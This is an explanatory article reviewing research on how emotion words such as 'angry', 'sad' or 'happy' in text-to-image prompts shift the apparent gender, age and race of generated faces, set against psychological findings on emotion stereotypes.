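# Emotion words in image prompts and the demographics of the people generated

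## What can an emotion word reveal about an image generator?

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Many prompts are emotion prompts, such as "a portrait of an angry person", which describe how a person feels but leave out their gender, age and race. The face in the picture still looks male or female, young or old, and of one race or another. Several groups of researchers have counted how often people of each apparent gender, age or race appear for different emotion words. They have compared these counts with emotion stereotypes, which are widely held beliefs that members of one group feel or show a certain emotion more than others do.

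The word "angry" has the largest effect on gender. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, generated 1,000 portraits per prompt with each of eight models. With no emotion word in the prompt, 57.6% of the faces were male-coded, meaning that a classification program labeled them male. Adding "angry" raised the share to 95.4%. "Male-coded" and "female-coded" describe only how a picture looks, because a generated face belongs to no real person and so has no gender identity.

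### From a prompt to a face

All eight models are diffusion models. Developers train such a model by adding random noise to captioned pictures and having it remove the noise, using the captions as a guide. The finished model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps (between 4 and 50 in this audit) until a picture remains, guided by a numerical version of the prompt. The captioned pictures come largely from the web. *A Friendly Face* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi, 2023) examined three systems, including Stable Diffusion, which was first trained on about 2.3 billion of these pictures.

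An image generator normally starts each run from different noise, so the same prompt can produce a different person every time. Researchers can therefore learn very little about the model from one picture of an angry man. Instead, they look at a prompt's demographic profile, the shares of apparent genders, ages and races among many pictures from that prompt.

A writer can mention "a person" without giving an age, but a photographic portrait can hardly avoid showing roughly how old the person looks. In *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) call this gap under-specification, a term from linguistics. One of their examples is "a monkey cutting a cake", which implies a cutting tool without naming one. They expected models to fill in unstated details from correlations in the training data, and warned that this raises the risk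 of stereotyping when the images show people. Such gaps are common in English because its grammar lets a writer mention a boss or a worker without giving a gender.

Text-to-image models return a picture for any prompt, even one that contains unknown terms, as Simonen, Kiviniemi and Johnston (2025) note in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, may return nearly the same picture for unrelated prompts that contain such terms.

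*GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) measured which attributes twelve image models fill in for 100 common concepts. In one example, 98% of the cookies were round. For "a princess at a children's party", FLUX.1-dev consistently produced a white princess with a dress and tiara. To find out where such defaults come from, the researchers selected captions from LAION, the collection of captioned web pictures used to train several versions of Stable Diffusion. Each caption named a thing but not the attribute being studied, such as a cookie but not its shape. Three Stable Diffusion models then generated pictures from these captions. The mix of attributes in the generated pictures correlated with the mix in the original pictures at 0.73 to 0.88. With newly written prompts, the correlation was 0.61 to 0.72.

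Rassin and colleagues explain this by noting that caption writers leave out whatever seems obvious. A picture of a yellow banana gets the caption "banana", and the model then produces yellow bananas for that word. Fraser and colleagues cite a similar finding about people. Captions in one well-known photograph collection seldom mention a baby's race unless the baby is Black or Asian. The measurements in *GRADE* mostly concern objects, so they make it plausible, but do not prove, that models fill in gender and age in the same way.

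What a model generates when a prompt leaves an attribute open can also differ from what it can generate on request. *DIMCIM* (Teotia, Ross and colleagues, 2025) measures the two separately. One model in the study seldom varied the colour of refrigerators by default, yet scored well once the prompt named a colour. The benchmark excludes people, but the emotion audit shows a similar difference. To check their classifier, Wei and colleagues wrote prompts that gave a gender, race and age as well as an emotion. For each of the six emotions, the classifier labelled at least 97% of the faces described as female in the prompts as female. The eight models can evidently draw angry women, but they rarely do so unless the prompt mentions a woman.

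### Ambiguous output and diverse output

Hutchinson and colleagues describe two ways a model can handle a prompt that doesn't specify what a person looks like. Under "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", the picture is as ambiguous as the text. A system could blur parts of the scene, draw a stick figure, or turn the person away from the viewer. Under "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", the system returns a set of pictures that together cover the possible readings, so that "a boss" yields many different people. Hutchinson and colleagues consider diverse output more practical, since many ambiguities of language have no visual equivalent, and they note that a system can combine both approaches.

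Ambiguous output works poorly for emotion prompts. Both approaches require the picture to show whatever the prompt specifies, which here is an emotion such as anger. Blurring the face or turning the person away hides the anger as well as the gender. A simple drawing might show anger without indicating gender, but a photographic portrait can hardly do this.

Fraser and colleagues gave DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion prompts with social traits, such as "portrait of a friendly person", and counted how often the pictures were demographically ambiguous. Three annotators judged each picture. At least one of them saw no cue to gender in 0% of the pictures from DALL-E 2 and 6% of those from each of the other two systems. For age, the share ranged from 4% to 11%. Some of these pictures showed a person facing away or behind an object, while others had blurred features or unreal skin colours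 such as purple. The word "portrait" made such pictures less likely, and the researchers excluded them before comparing groups.

The emotion audit by Wei and colleagues also excluded unclear pictures, replacing every image in which their software found no face. Replacements were most common for "fearful", because several models drew people with both hands over their faces. The demographic counts in both studies therefore describe only the pictures in which a person was clear enough to classify.

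OpenAI had tried to make DALL-E 2's output more diverse by varying the people it shows when a prompt doesn't specify their demographics. In tests by Fraser and colleagues, DALL-E 2 produced a more even range of skin colours than the other two systems, but it still produced more men than women for both favourable and unfavourable traits.

Producing diverse output also requires deciding which mix of people counts as diverse, and Hutchinson and colleagues leave that open. In their example, neither a portrait of a Black woman nor the phrase "an angry person" is offensive, but generating the portrait in response to the phrase may reproduce the stereotype of the "angry black woman". Yet a diverse set of angry people would also include Black women. A viewer therefore cannot tell from one such picture whether the model produces a varied set or links anger to Black women, and would need to check how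 often each group appears across many pictures.

### The logic of the test

Psychologists who study stereotypes usually start from a group and ask people which traits they associate with it. Fraser and colleagues did the reverse, putting the trait in the prompt and looking at which people appeared. To apply this test to emotions, researchers vary only the emotion word and count who appears. They then compare the counts with the same model's output without the word, and with what people are known to believe about the emotion.

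Wei and colleagues used the prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a [emotion] person, front-facing" and filled the slot with happy, sad, angry, surprised, disgusted or fearful. The program FairFace then estimated the gender, race and age of each face. Because the rest of the prompt stays fixed, a large difference between two sets of 1,000 faces probably comes from the emotion word. Adding any adjective might have the same effect, but adding "happy" left the male-coded share practically unchanged at 57.7%.

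A model's neutral baseline is the set of people it generates when the slot is left out. "Neutral" means that the prompt contains no emotion word, not that it requests a blank expression. The baseline matters because the gender split varies widely between models even without an emotion word. With the neutral prompt, 3.0% of the faces from the model Proteus were female-coded, compared with 95.1% of those from SANA. If 97% of a model's angry faces were male-coded, that would show no effect of the word on gender for Proteus, but an almost complete reversal for SANA.

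The 57.6% figure for all eight models together is an average over models that mostly generate men, models that mostly generate women, and two that are close to an even split. Proteus already generated almost only men, so the rise to 95.4% must come mainly from other models. Only about 366 of the 8,000 angry faces were female-coded. Even if SANA had produced all of them, its own count of female-coded faces would still have fallen from 951 in 1,000 to 366.

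### Three questions that are easy to confuse

It is tempting to read the result for anger as proof that image generators hold a sexist view of anger. That reading runs together three questions:

- Does the emotion word change who appears?
- Does the change match a stereotype?
- Does a match show that the model is biased?

Comparing the output with the neutral baseline shows whether the word changes who appears, and it requires no knowledge of stereotypes. Fraser and colleagues found that DALL-E 2 generated more men than women even with no trait word in the prompt, and they found no significant gender difference between the favourable and unfavourable ends of any of their three groups of traits. Without the baseline, someone who asked the system for a threatening person in 2022 and received mostly men might have wrongly concluded that it linked threat with men.

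An emotion prompt matches a stereotype when it shifts the demographic profile of the generated people towards the group that the stereotype names. Identifying a match therefore requires evidence about people's stereotypes as well as about the images. In the psychological research that Wei and colleagues cite, people associate anger more with men, and sadness and fear more with women. The shift for "angry" matches this pattern, but "sad" raised the male-coded share to 73.9%, contrary to the stereotype. An emotion word can thus strongly affect who appears without matching a stereotype.

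The result for sadness also weakens the evidence that image generators have learned a stereotype about angry men. A model that produces more men for unpleasant emotions in general will match that stereotype even if it has learned nothing specific to anger. Wei and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, but it is probably incomplete, since "angry" raised the male-coded share by 38 percentage points and "sad" by only 16.

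An emotional prompt can also lead away from men. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 images from the prompt "A photo of the face of an emotional person", and they describe the faces as having stereotypically white feminine features. They present sample images rather than counts, so the result is hard to compare with the audit's percentages, but it suggests that a general word for emotionality and the name of a particular emotion can have opposite effects on the gender of the people generated.

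Whether a match shows bias depends on the definition of bias. *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (Dogan, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) uses "associational bias" for a model's tendency to reproduce or strengthen stereotyped links between concepts and groups, even when the input gives no demographic information. By this definition, a learned link between anger and men counts as bias, regardless of how many men are actually angry.

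A stricter test is whether the model exaggerates a real difference. Bianchi and colleagues applied it to occupations, for which official statistics exist. By a model-based estimate, 99% of the software developers that Stable Diffusion generated were white, compared with 56% of software developers in the United States. That gap is evidence that the model exaggerates the real difference.

No comparable statistic exists for "an angry person". Researchers could survey men and women about how often they feel angry, but the gap between them need not be the same for feeling anger, showing it and appearing angry in a captioned photograph. A share of 95.4% might exaggerate a real difference in behaviour, or it might reflect a difference that exists only in the pictures people choose to take and caption.

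## Which emotions do people associate with which groups?

People in many cultures expect women to be more emotional than men. *The Intersection of Gender-Related Facial Appearance and Facial Displays of Emotion* (Adams, Hess and Kleck, 2015) reviews the research on this belief and reports that men and women, young and old, share it. According to Brescoll (2016), the gap people expect between women's and men's emotional expressiveness is often two to four times as large as the gaps they expect in personality or cognitive ability.

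Besides this general belief, people hold beliefs about particular emotions, some of which they associate with men. If a prompt naming one of those emotions produces more women, the images don't match the stereotype for that emotion. A test of whether image generators follow stereotypes therefore has to treat each emotion separately.

### Beliefs about women and men

Wei and colleagues take their list of stereotypes partly from *The Gender Stereotyping of Emotions* (Plant, Hyde and colleagues, 2000). In the first of its three studies, participants said how often they believed women and men experience and express each of 19 emotions. They believed that women experience and express most of them, including sadness, fear and sympathy, more often than men do. They thought men experience and express anger and pride more often.

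The other two studies tested whether such beliefs affect how people read a face. In the second, participants rated photographs of adults whose expressions could pass for either anger or sadness, and they judged the women to be sadder and less angry than the men. Even when a woman posed unmistakable anger, participants saw a mixture of anger and sadness. In the third, expectant parents watched a video of a baby with a similarly ambiguous expression. Only men who held strong gender stereotypes read the baby's expression in line with them, so people do not apply these beliefs equally in every situation.

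Participants in the first study gave the same general pattern of answers about what women and men feel and what they show. But Adams and colleagues report that people expect clear differences in how women and men express anger, fear, sadness and joy, and much smaller differences in what they feel. One explanation in their review is that people think men hide their feelings, so a man may be as sad as a woman but less likely to look it.

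The phrase "a sad person" describes a feeling, but a portrait has to show it. Generated faces are therefore better compared with beliefs about who expresses an emotion than with beliefs about who feels it. For sadness and fear, beliefs about expression also imply a larger shift towards women.

In their review, Adams and colleagues report that people expect men to show emotions that assert power, such as anger, contempt and pride, and women to show happiness, fear and sadness. The review links this to social roles, because people expect women to nurture and reassure others, which smiling helps them do, and men to seek status, for which anger can be useful. Children aged three to five already expect more anger from men and more joy, fear and sadness from women. *Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) found similar associations in language models.

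### What the audit's sources support

Besides the stereotypes about anger, sadness and fear, Wei and colleagues list one that links disgust with men. For all four, they cite Plant and colleagues and *Stereotypes Bias Social Class Perception from Faces* by Bjornsdottir and Beacon (2024).

Plant and colleagues found evidence that people hold the stereotypes about anger, sadness and fear. In summarizing their results, they do not mention disgust, and they name only anger and pride as more typical of men.

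Bjornsdottir and Beacon instead asked British participants to sort faces into rich and poor on first impression. In the experiment that involved emotion, 174 people judged 144 Black and White men and women, each with a neutral, happy or angry expression. On average, participants called the happy faces rich 55% of the time, the neutral faces 41% and the angry faces 32%. The experiment included no disgusted, sad or fearful faces, and participants were not asked which sex feels or shows an emotion more. Bjornsdottir and Beacon mention that people associate happiness with women and anger with men, but they cite the review by Adams and colleagues for this.

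*Negative Emotion and Perceived Social Class* (Bjornsdottir and Rule, 2020) found that viewers judge people with sad, angry, disgusted or fearful expressions to be lower class than people with neutral ones. Bjornsdottir and Rule concluded that viewers rely on valence (how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is) rather than the specific emotion. Wei and colleagues contrast the valence pattern they found in image models with human stereotypes. That contrast is sound for gender, but people's judgments of class also follow a valence pattern.

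Other work does support a link between disgust and men. *Identification of Emotional Facial Expressions*, a study of how people recognise expressions, describes anger and disgust as culturally masculine. *Not Only Top-Down* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2020) likewise groups disgust with anger, contempt and pride. Both are summarising older research here, so their agreement adds less evidence than it might seem to.

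Adams and colleagues describe a more direct test, which three of them ran with another colleague. The researchers invented an alien society, Deluvia, in which men and women have the same social roles and a third gender, the caregivers, raises all the children. They also varied how dominant the aliens' faces looked. Participants expected aliens with dominant faces to show more anger, disgust and contempt, and less happiness, fear, sadness and surprise, whatever their gender. They expected caregivers to show less anger, disgust and contempt, and more fear, sadness and surprise, however dominant their faces looked. Whether an alien was male or female made no difference in itself. This suggests that people associate disgust with dominance rather than with maleness itself, though in the real world they usually expect men to be more dominant.

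"Disgust" can also mean revulsion at something dirty or rotten, which American undergraduates expect a typical woman to feel more easily than a typical man. The prompt "a disgusted person" does not specify which kind. More male-coded faces would fit the stereotype about power but contradict the one about revulsion, so disgust is the least certain of the four stereotypes that Wei and colleagues list.

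They list no gender stereotype for surprise, although "surprised" is one of their six emotion words. Zhu and colleagues include surprise among the emotions that people believe occur more often in women. Participants in the Deluvia experiment expected more surprise from caregivers and less from dominant faces, which also suggests an association with women. There is less evidence for surprise than for sadness or fear, but enough to make a prediction.

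### Race and culture

Research on race and emotion has concentrated on anger. Bjornsdottir and Beacon cite experiments by Hugenberg and Bodenhausen (2003, 2004) and by Halberstadt and colleagues (2022) on a stereotype that links Black people with anger. People perceive anger more readily in Black faces than in White ones, and the stereotype also affects how they perceive a face's race. The second effect is the closer parallel to an emotion prompt, which specifies an emotion but not a race. If the parallel holds, "angry" will raise the share of Black people among the generated faces.

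Bjornsdottir and Beacon found in an experiment that an angry expression lowered the perceived class of Black faces more than that of White faces. They attribute this to several stereotypes adding up, since Black people are thought to be both angrier and poorer, and unpleasant emotions are also associated with poverty.

The stereotype of the "angry Black woman", which Hutchinson and colleagues used as an example, is harder to turn into a prediction. People associate anger with men and with Black people of either sex, which together would suggest a stereotype of angry Black men. But Bjornsdottir and Beacon cite research in which people's stereotypes about combinations of race and gender differ from their stereotypes about each group separately. In their own data, the extra effect of anger on how wealthy Black faces seemed did not depend on gender. This is weak evidence against the stereotype,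 because participants judged wealth and not anger. A test for the stereotype in an image model should check whether adding "angry" to a prompt raises the share of Black women among the women generated.

Emotion stereotypes also depend on who holds them. Among the ethnic groups psychologists have compared in the United States, European Americans distinguish most sharply between women's and men's emotions. For example, they expect men to express more pride than women, whereas African Americans expect no difference. Zhu and colleagues cite research finding that people in Canada, the United States and Japan consider it more appropriate for women to express sadness, while people in Singapore consider it more appropriate for men. Adams and colleagues nonetheless report that the broader pattern, which associates powerful emotions with men and powerless ones with women, is strongly consistent across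 cultures.

Zhu and colleagues tested the stereotype in Beijing, which is useful because four of the eight models in the audit come from China. They showed 57 undergraduates two computer-generated East Asian faces for a quarter of a second. The students then added two digits that had appeared beside the faces and reported either the emotion or the gender of one face. When both faces had the same expression, the students misremembered fearful men as angry in 36% of trials and fearful women as angry in 23%. They misremembered angry women as fearful in 34% of trials and angry men as fearful in 23%. When the second face had the other expression, the error rates for fearful men and angry women rose to almost half.

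The expression had no such effect on the students' memory of gender, but Zhu and colleagues had deliberately chosen faces that looked clearly male or clearly female. An emotion prompt specifies the emotion and leaves the gender open, so it more closely resembles a 2009 experiment with androgynous faces, described by Adams and colleagues. In that experiment, an angry expression made viewers more likely to see a man, while a smiling mouth combined with fearful eyes made them more likely to see a woman.

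### The overlap between expression and facial structure

Besides beliefs about men and women, facial structure may also make angry faces look male. Low, heavy eyebrows, thin lips and a square jaw are more common in men than in women, and people read them as signs of maturity and dominance. An angry expression lowers the brows, presses the lips together and pushes the jaw forward, which briefly gives any face some of the features of a mature man's. Fear widens the eyes and raises the brows, which makes a face look more like a baby's. Women's faces also tend to be rounder, with higher brows.

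Adams and colleagues discuss several tests of this idea. Marsh, Adams and Kleck (2005) found that the eyes and brows of angry and fearful expressions influence impressions of warmth, naivety and honesty much as mature and babyish features do. Becker and colleagues (2007) found that angry expressions physically resemble male faces, while happy and fearful expressions resemble female ones. Viewers also detect anger faster on men's faces than on women's.

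Two experiments with neural networks suggest that the resemblance between certain types of faces and emotional expressions exists even without cultural learning. Zebrowitz and colleagues trained a network to distinguish babyish from mature faces and then gave it emotional expressions. It detected babyishness in surprised faces and maturity in angry ones, probably because of the height of the brows. A second network, trained on emotional expressions, then processed neutral faces. Male faces activated its anger output more strongly, and female faces activated its surprise output more strongly. When the researchers controlled for these resemblances, people's stereotyped judgments of the same faces became weaker.

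Adams and colleagues conclude that the stereotypes come partly from facial structure. But viewers do not always see more anger in men. In another experiment, researchers gave identical faces male or female hairstyles, and viewers judged anger as more intense on the "women" and smiles as more intense on the "men". Zhu and colleagues mention a possible explanation: people who rarely expect anger from women assume that a woman who looks angry must be very angry. People can therefore rate anger as more intense in women while believing that it is more common in men, and only the belief about how common it is concerns who is likely to appear when somebody describes an angry person.

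In the same research, Adams and colleagues report that people see neutral faces with babyish features as more joyful, fearful and sad, and neutral faces with mature features as angrier. "Mature" here refers to the shape of the brows, lips and jaw, so a man of 25 can have a mature face. The finding suggests that "angry" should produce fewer childlike faces than "fearful", but it gives no reason to expect people in their fifties rather than their thirties. Neither of the two sources that Wei and colleagues cite tests whether people believe that older people are sad or irritable, which would be a different kind of evidence.

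### How women and men actually differ

Some emotion stereotypes are partly accurate, most clearly the one about smiling. Women smile more than men across situations and cultures, according to Adams and colleagues, and in school yearbooks adult women smile nearly 45% more often. *Emotion and Gender Typicality Cue Sexual Orientation Differently in Women and Men* also reports a real difference, but a smaller one than the stereotype suggests. Such differences can reverse when people have roles that are unusual for their sex, such as men who work in childcare. The yearbook figure is the most relevant to image generators because it comes from posed portraits. If "happy" shifts the output towards women, part of the reason may be that women smile more in posed photos.

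The evidence on feelings is less consistent. Adams and colleagues find almost no difference between what men and women report feeling. But when Chentsova Dutton and Tsai (2007) asked European Americans and Hmong Americans to relive emotional episodes, women reported more intense anger and love than men did, and smiled more while reliving happiness and love. The pattern was similar in both ethnic groups.

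*Basic Affective Systems and Sex Differences* calls the idea that anger is masculine a "cultural prejudice" and cites a study in which adult women tended to report more anger than men. It also cites several studies in which women feel more fear. The stereotype that women are more fearful may therefore have some basis in experience, but self-reports give little support to the stereotype about anger.

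However, *Gender Differences in Emotional Response* suggests that men may describe their emotions according to what others expect of them, including that they stay brave and calm. Some of the self-reported difference in fear could therefore come from the stereotype. Men may also show more anger without feeling more of it. Adams and colleagues report that in traditional relationships, men appear to exaggerate their anger and women appear to suppress it.

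### From beliefs to predictions

Most of this research concerns how often women and men show an emotion, whereas an emotion prompt starts from the emotion. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, connects the two:

P(man | angry) / P(woman | angry) = [P(man) / P(woman)] × [P(angry | man) / P(angry | woman)]

The first ratio on the right is the neutral baseline, and the second represents the belief about anger. The audit's baseline of 57.6% male-coded faces is about 1.36 men to each woman. Someone who believed that men look angry twice as often as women would double this to 2.72 and expect 73% of angry people to be men. To expect the 95.4% that the models produced, they would have to believe that men look angry about 15 times as often as women.

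This calculation is only an illustration, because it uses averages over all eight models, and psychologists' rating scales do not normally yield ratios such as "twice as often". The research predicts the direction of a shift but not its size.

The table lists the predicted direction for each emotion word in the audit, relative to the neutral baseline. "None" means the research described above gives no prediction. The predictions for age are based entirely on facial features, not on beliefs about age groups.

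| Emotion word | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | More men | More mature features | More Black people relative to White people |
| Disgusted | Disputed: more men if disgust signals power, more women if it means revulsion | None | None |
| Sad | More women, though norms differ in Singapore | More babyish features | None |
| Fearful | More women | More babyish features | None |
| Surprised | More women, on thinner evidence | More babyish features | None |
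| Happy | More women | More babyish features | None |

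## Who appears when the prompt says angry, sad, afraid, disgusted, surprised or happy?

### The neutral baseline

When the prompt had no emotion word, 57.6% of the 8,000 faces that Wei and colleagues generated were male-coded. FairFace labelled 49.0% of the faces White, 26.3% Asian and 8.0% Black. The remaining 16.7% looked Indian, Latino or Middle Eastern, which the researchers merged into one group, "Others", because both FairFace and human raters often confuse these categories. Most faces (80.3%) looked 20 to 39 years old, while 11.6% looked like teenagers, 7.5% looked 40 to 59 and 0.5% looked 60 or older.

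The models behind these averages differ widely. The table gives each model's male-coded share and its distance from the world population in race and age. Distance is measured as total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. A TVD of 0 means the two sets are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap. Proteus's TVD of 0.81 for race means that 81% of its faces would have to change racial category to match the world population.

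| Model | Male-coded (%) | Race TVD | Age TVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX | 64 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Proteus | 97 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| SD3 | 83 | 0.23 | 0.67 |
| SANA | 5 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Hunyuan | 18 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Qwen | 87 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Kolors | 54 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Wan2.1 | 53 | 0.39 | 0.67 |

Apart from those for Proteus and SANA, the male-coded shares follow from each model's published distance from the world's gender split.

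SANA and Hunyuan supply more than half of the female-coded faces in the baseline, so the pooled gender results depend heavily on how these two models respond to an emotion word. Both models are also unusual in other ways, since more than 60% of SANA's neutral faces looked like White teenage girls and about 90% of Hunyuan's looked Asian.

The first four models in the table come from Western developers and the last four from Chinese ones. Wei and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups in their distance from the world population, though a comparison of four models with four can detect only a very large difference. The language of the prompt greatly affected one model, Kolors, which generated about 50% women when the neutral prompt was in English and almost none when it was in Chinese. All the emotion prompts were in English.

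The next table gives the pooled results for each prompt, in percent.

| Prompt | Male-coded | White | Black | Asian | Others | Under 20 | 20–39 | 40–59 | 60+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 57.6 | 49.0 | 8.0 | 26.3 | 16.7 | 11.7 | 80.3 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Angry | 95.4 | 63.1 | 13.1 | 2.5 | 21.4 | 0.3 | 40.4 | 53.8 | 5.5 |
| Disgusted | 90.8 | 81.4 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 15.1 | 0.4 | 56.3 | 40.8 | 2.5 |
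| Surprised | 79.5 | 83.9 | 3.3 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 96.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Sad | 73.9 | 72.7 | 2.7 | 10.6 | 14.1 | 2.1 | 77.0 | 19.9 | 1.0 |
| Fearful | 73.3 | 81.8 | 3.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 1.2 | 75.3 | 21.0 | 2.5 |
| Happy | 57.7 | 42.7 | 19.2 | 18.0 | 20.1 | 7.7 | 86.4 | 5.5 | 0.4 |

### Anger

"Angry" shifted the output further towards men than any other word, as the stereotype predicts. Several models showed this shift. In their analysis of attractiveness, Wei and colleagues compared men with women only for models that had generated at least 10 of each with both the neutral and the emotion prompt. Four models didn't meet this condition for anger, so each produced fewer than 10 women among 1,000 angry people.

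The match does not show exactly what the models have learned. *Facial appearance, gender, and emotion expression* describes two studies in which researchers equated men's and women's faces for visible signs of dominance and friendliness. Participants then rated the women as angrier and the men as happier, the reverse of the usual stereotype. A model might similarly connect "angry" with low brows and a square jaw, and produce men because faces with these features usually look male. The audit measured apparent gender but not these features, so it cannot distinguish a link between anger and men from one between anger and dominant-looking faces.

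The effect on age was even larger. The share of faces that looked 40 to 59 rose from 7.5% to 53.8%, while teenagers almost disappeared. The research on facial structure predicted more mature features but no particular age, so it does not explain why the typical angry face is a middle-aged man's. The paper's title refers to "grumpy old men", but only 5.5% of the angry faces looked 60 or older, though this is about eleven times the baseline share.

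For race, the prediction was that the ratio of Black to White people would rise. The Black share rose from 8.0% to 13.1%, but the White share also rose, so the ratio changed less, from 16 Black faces per 100 White ones to 21. This matches the predicted direction, and on its own it looks like the stereotype of the angry Black person.

However, "happy" raised the Black share by more than twice as much as "angry" did, to 19.2%, and brought the ratio to 45 per 100. The higher Black share under "angry" is therefore not enough to show that the models associate Black people with anger, since the same reasoning would show an even stronger association with happiness. The "Others" group also grew under these two emotions and shrank under the other four, so the pattern is not limited to Black people.

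Comparing anger with the other unpleasant emotions gives more support to the stereotype as an explanation. The Black share fell to between 1.4% and 3.9% under sadness, fear and disgust, but rose under anger. Perhaps unpleasant words generally lead models to generate White faces in place of Black ones, and a specific link between anger and Black people counteracts this. However, the Black share also rose under happiness, which the stereotype does not explain, so the audit gives only weak support for it. The counts are pooled across models, so they also do not show whether the extra Black faces came from most of the models or only a few.

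The audit provides even less evidence about the "angry Black woman". The eight models generated 1,049 angry Black people but only 366 angry women of any race, so at least 683 of the angry Black people were men. Black women were already rare in the baseline, where four of the models generated no young Black women. Even the share of Black women among the 366 would describe only half of the models, since the other half generated almost no angry women.

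### Disgust

"Disgusted" produced 90.8% male-coded faces. This fits the prediction for disgust as a sign of power and contradicts the one for disgust as revulsion. It is not a second clear success for the stereotypes, because there may be no stereotype of the disgusted man for the models to match. According to Brescoll, people expect only anger and pride more from men than from women.

Raters could help settle which kind of disgust the models draw by sorting the 8,000 faces into people sneering at someone and people recoiling from a bad smell, since the two expressions differ. If most of the men were recoiling, the result would contradict the only stereotype that applies to them.

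Prompts for disgust also produced people who looked older, with 40.8% appearing 40 to 59. Only 1.4% of the disgusted faces were Black and 2.1% Asian, the lowest share for each group under any prompt. The psychological research included no prediction about age or race for disgust.

### Sadness and fear

The stereotypes most clearly fail to predict the results for sadness and fear. People expect both emotions more from women, yet "sad" raised the male-coded share to 73.9% and "fearful" to 73.3%. By the calculation in the previous section, someone who expected these results would have to believe that men look sad or fearful about twice as often as women do.

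The pooled result does not hold equally for every model. SANA's combined profile of gender, race and age changed so little under either word that at least about two-thirds of its sad and fearful people must still have been female-coded. But SANA's female-coded share started at 95%, so its pictures of sad women probably reflect its general tendency to generate women rather than a link between women and sadness.

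The age prediction also fails for sadness and fear. Research on facial structure associates both emotions with babyish features, but the share of people who looked 40 to 59 rose to 19.9% for "sad" and 21.0% for "fearful", and teenagers became much rarer. The research also implies that angry people should look more mature than fearful ones, and they did. About 59% of the angry people looked 40 or older, compared with about 24% of the fearful ones.

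Both words also raised the White share of the people generated, to 72.7% for sadness and 81.8% for fear, and lowered the share of every other group.

### Surprise

There was only weak evidence that people associate surprise with women, and 79.5% of the faces the models generated for "surprised" were male-coded. "Surprised" also had the largest effect on race of the six words. It raised the share of White faces by 35 percentage points to 83.9%, more than twice the increase for "angry".

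Unlike the unpleasant emotions, "surprised" shifted the output towards younger faces. Of the 8,000 people generated, 96.6% looked 20 to 39 and only 33 looked older. The shift was stronger than for "happy": the share of people who looked under 40 was 92.0% in the baseline, 94.1% for "happy" and 99.6% for "surprised". Wei and colleagues nevertheless conclude that happiness is the only emotion that moves the output towards younger faces.

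This only partly matches the prediction of more babyish features. The middle-aged people disappeared, but so did most of the teenagers. The under-20 share fell from 11.7% to 3.0%, and all six emotion words reduced it. SANA supplied most of the teenagers in the baseline, so the drop may largely reflect one model's tendency to draw teenage girls when the prompt doesn't mention emotion.

### Happiness

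People expect more happiness, and more intense happiness, from women, according to Chentsova Dutton and Tsai. Yet "happy" hardly changed the male-coded share, a difference well within chance (p = 0.91). The pooled result does not match the stereotype, though changes in opposite directions might cancel out across the eight models.

The phrase "happy young women" in the paper's title describes a contrast between emotions. Women made up 42.4% of the happy people, compared with 26.7% of the fearful and 4.6% of the angry ones. This was the highest share for any named emotion, but it was no higher than the share when the prompt named no emotion. It therefore does not count as a stereotype match, which requires a shift from that baseline.

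Adding "happy" may cause no shift because the models' default person already looks fairly happy. Wei and colleagues suggest that the models favour youthful, cheerful faces because these are common in idealised pictures on the web. Raters could test this by judging how happy the faces from neutral prompts look.

The explanation works less well for race. "Happy" more than doubled the Black share and was the only one of the six words to lower the White share, but it also lowered the Asian share, from 26.3% to 18.0%. The Asian share fell under all six words, most of all under disgust and anger. This is one of the most consistent results in the audit, and none of the stereotypes in the previous section predicts it.

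### Changes in combinations of gender, race and age

Separate percentages for gender, race and age can hide how the three change together. Wei and colleagues therefore also divided the faces into 24 combinations, such as young Asian women or middle-aged White men, and compared the mix under each emotion with the neutral mix. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which, with base-2 logarithms, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

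Hunyuan showed the largest change, 0.90 under anger, and the people it draws for "an angry person" hardly overlap demographically with those it draws for "a person". Its neutral faces were about 82% female-coded and 90% Asian. The angry faces from all eight models included only 366 women and 197 Asian people, so even if Hunyuan had produced them all, most of its angry people would have been men and most would not have been Asian.

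Other models changed far less. An earlier version of the audit gives the divergences in natural logarithms. Converted to the 0-to-1 scale, its figures for anger are about 0.25 for Wan2.1 and 0.30 for Qwen. Proteus reached about 0.69 even though its neutral faces were already 97% male-coded. That share could rise by only three percentage points, so most of the model's response to "angry" must have come from changes in age and race.

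SANA's response depended heavily on the emotion word. Its divergence was about 0.07 for sadness and 0.09 for fear, but 0.63 for anger, so an unpleasant emotion was not always enough to change who appeared much.

### Attractiveness

Wei and colleagues also measured how attractive the faces looked, to learn whether the image models reproduce the attractiveness halo effect, the tendency to credit good-looking people with other good qualities, including happiness. They averaged estimates from four classifiers trained on people's ratings of photographs, each of which rated a face's attractiveness as low, medium or high.

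| Prompt | Low attractiveness (%) | High attractiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 3.4 | 16.0 |
| Happy | 4.3 | 12.2 |
| Angry | 17.3 | 4.8 |
| Surprised | 20.4 | 2.8 |
| Sad | 20.6 | 4.4 |
| Fearful | 27.2 | 2.5 |
| Disgusted | 46.0 | 1.7 |

The halo effect would explain why happy people scored as more attractive than people with any other named emotion, but not why they scored slightly lower than people with no named emotion. An earlier version of the audit, which used a single classifier, found slightly more highly attractive faces when the prompt named happiness. Changing the classifier reversed that result, so small differences in these scores deserve little weight.

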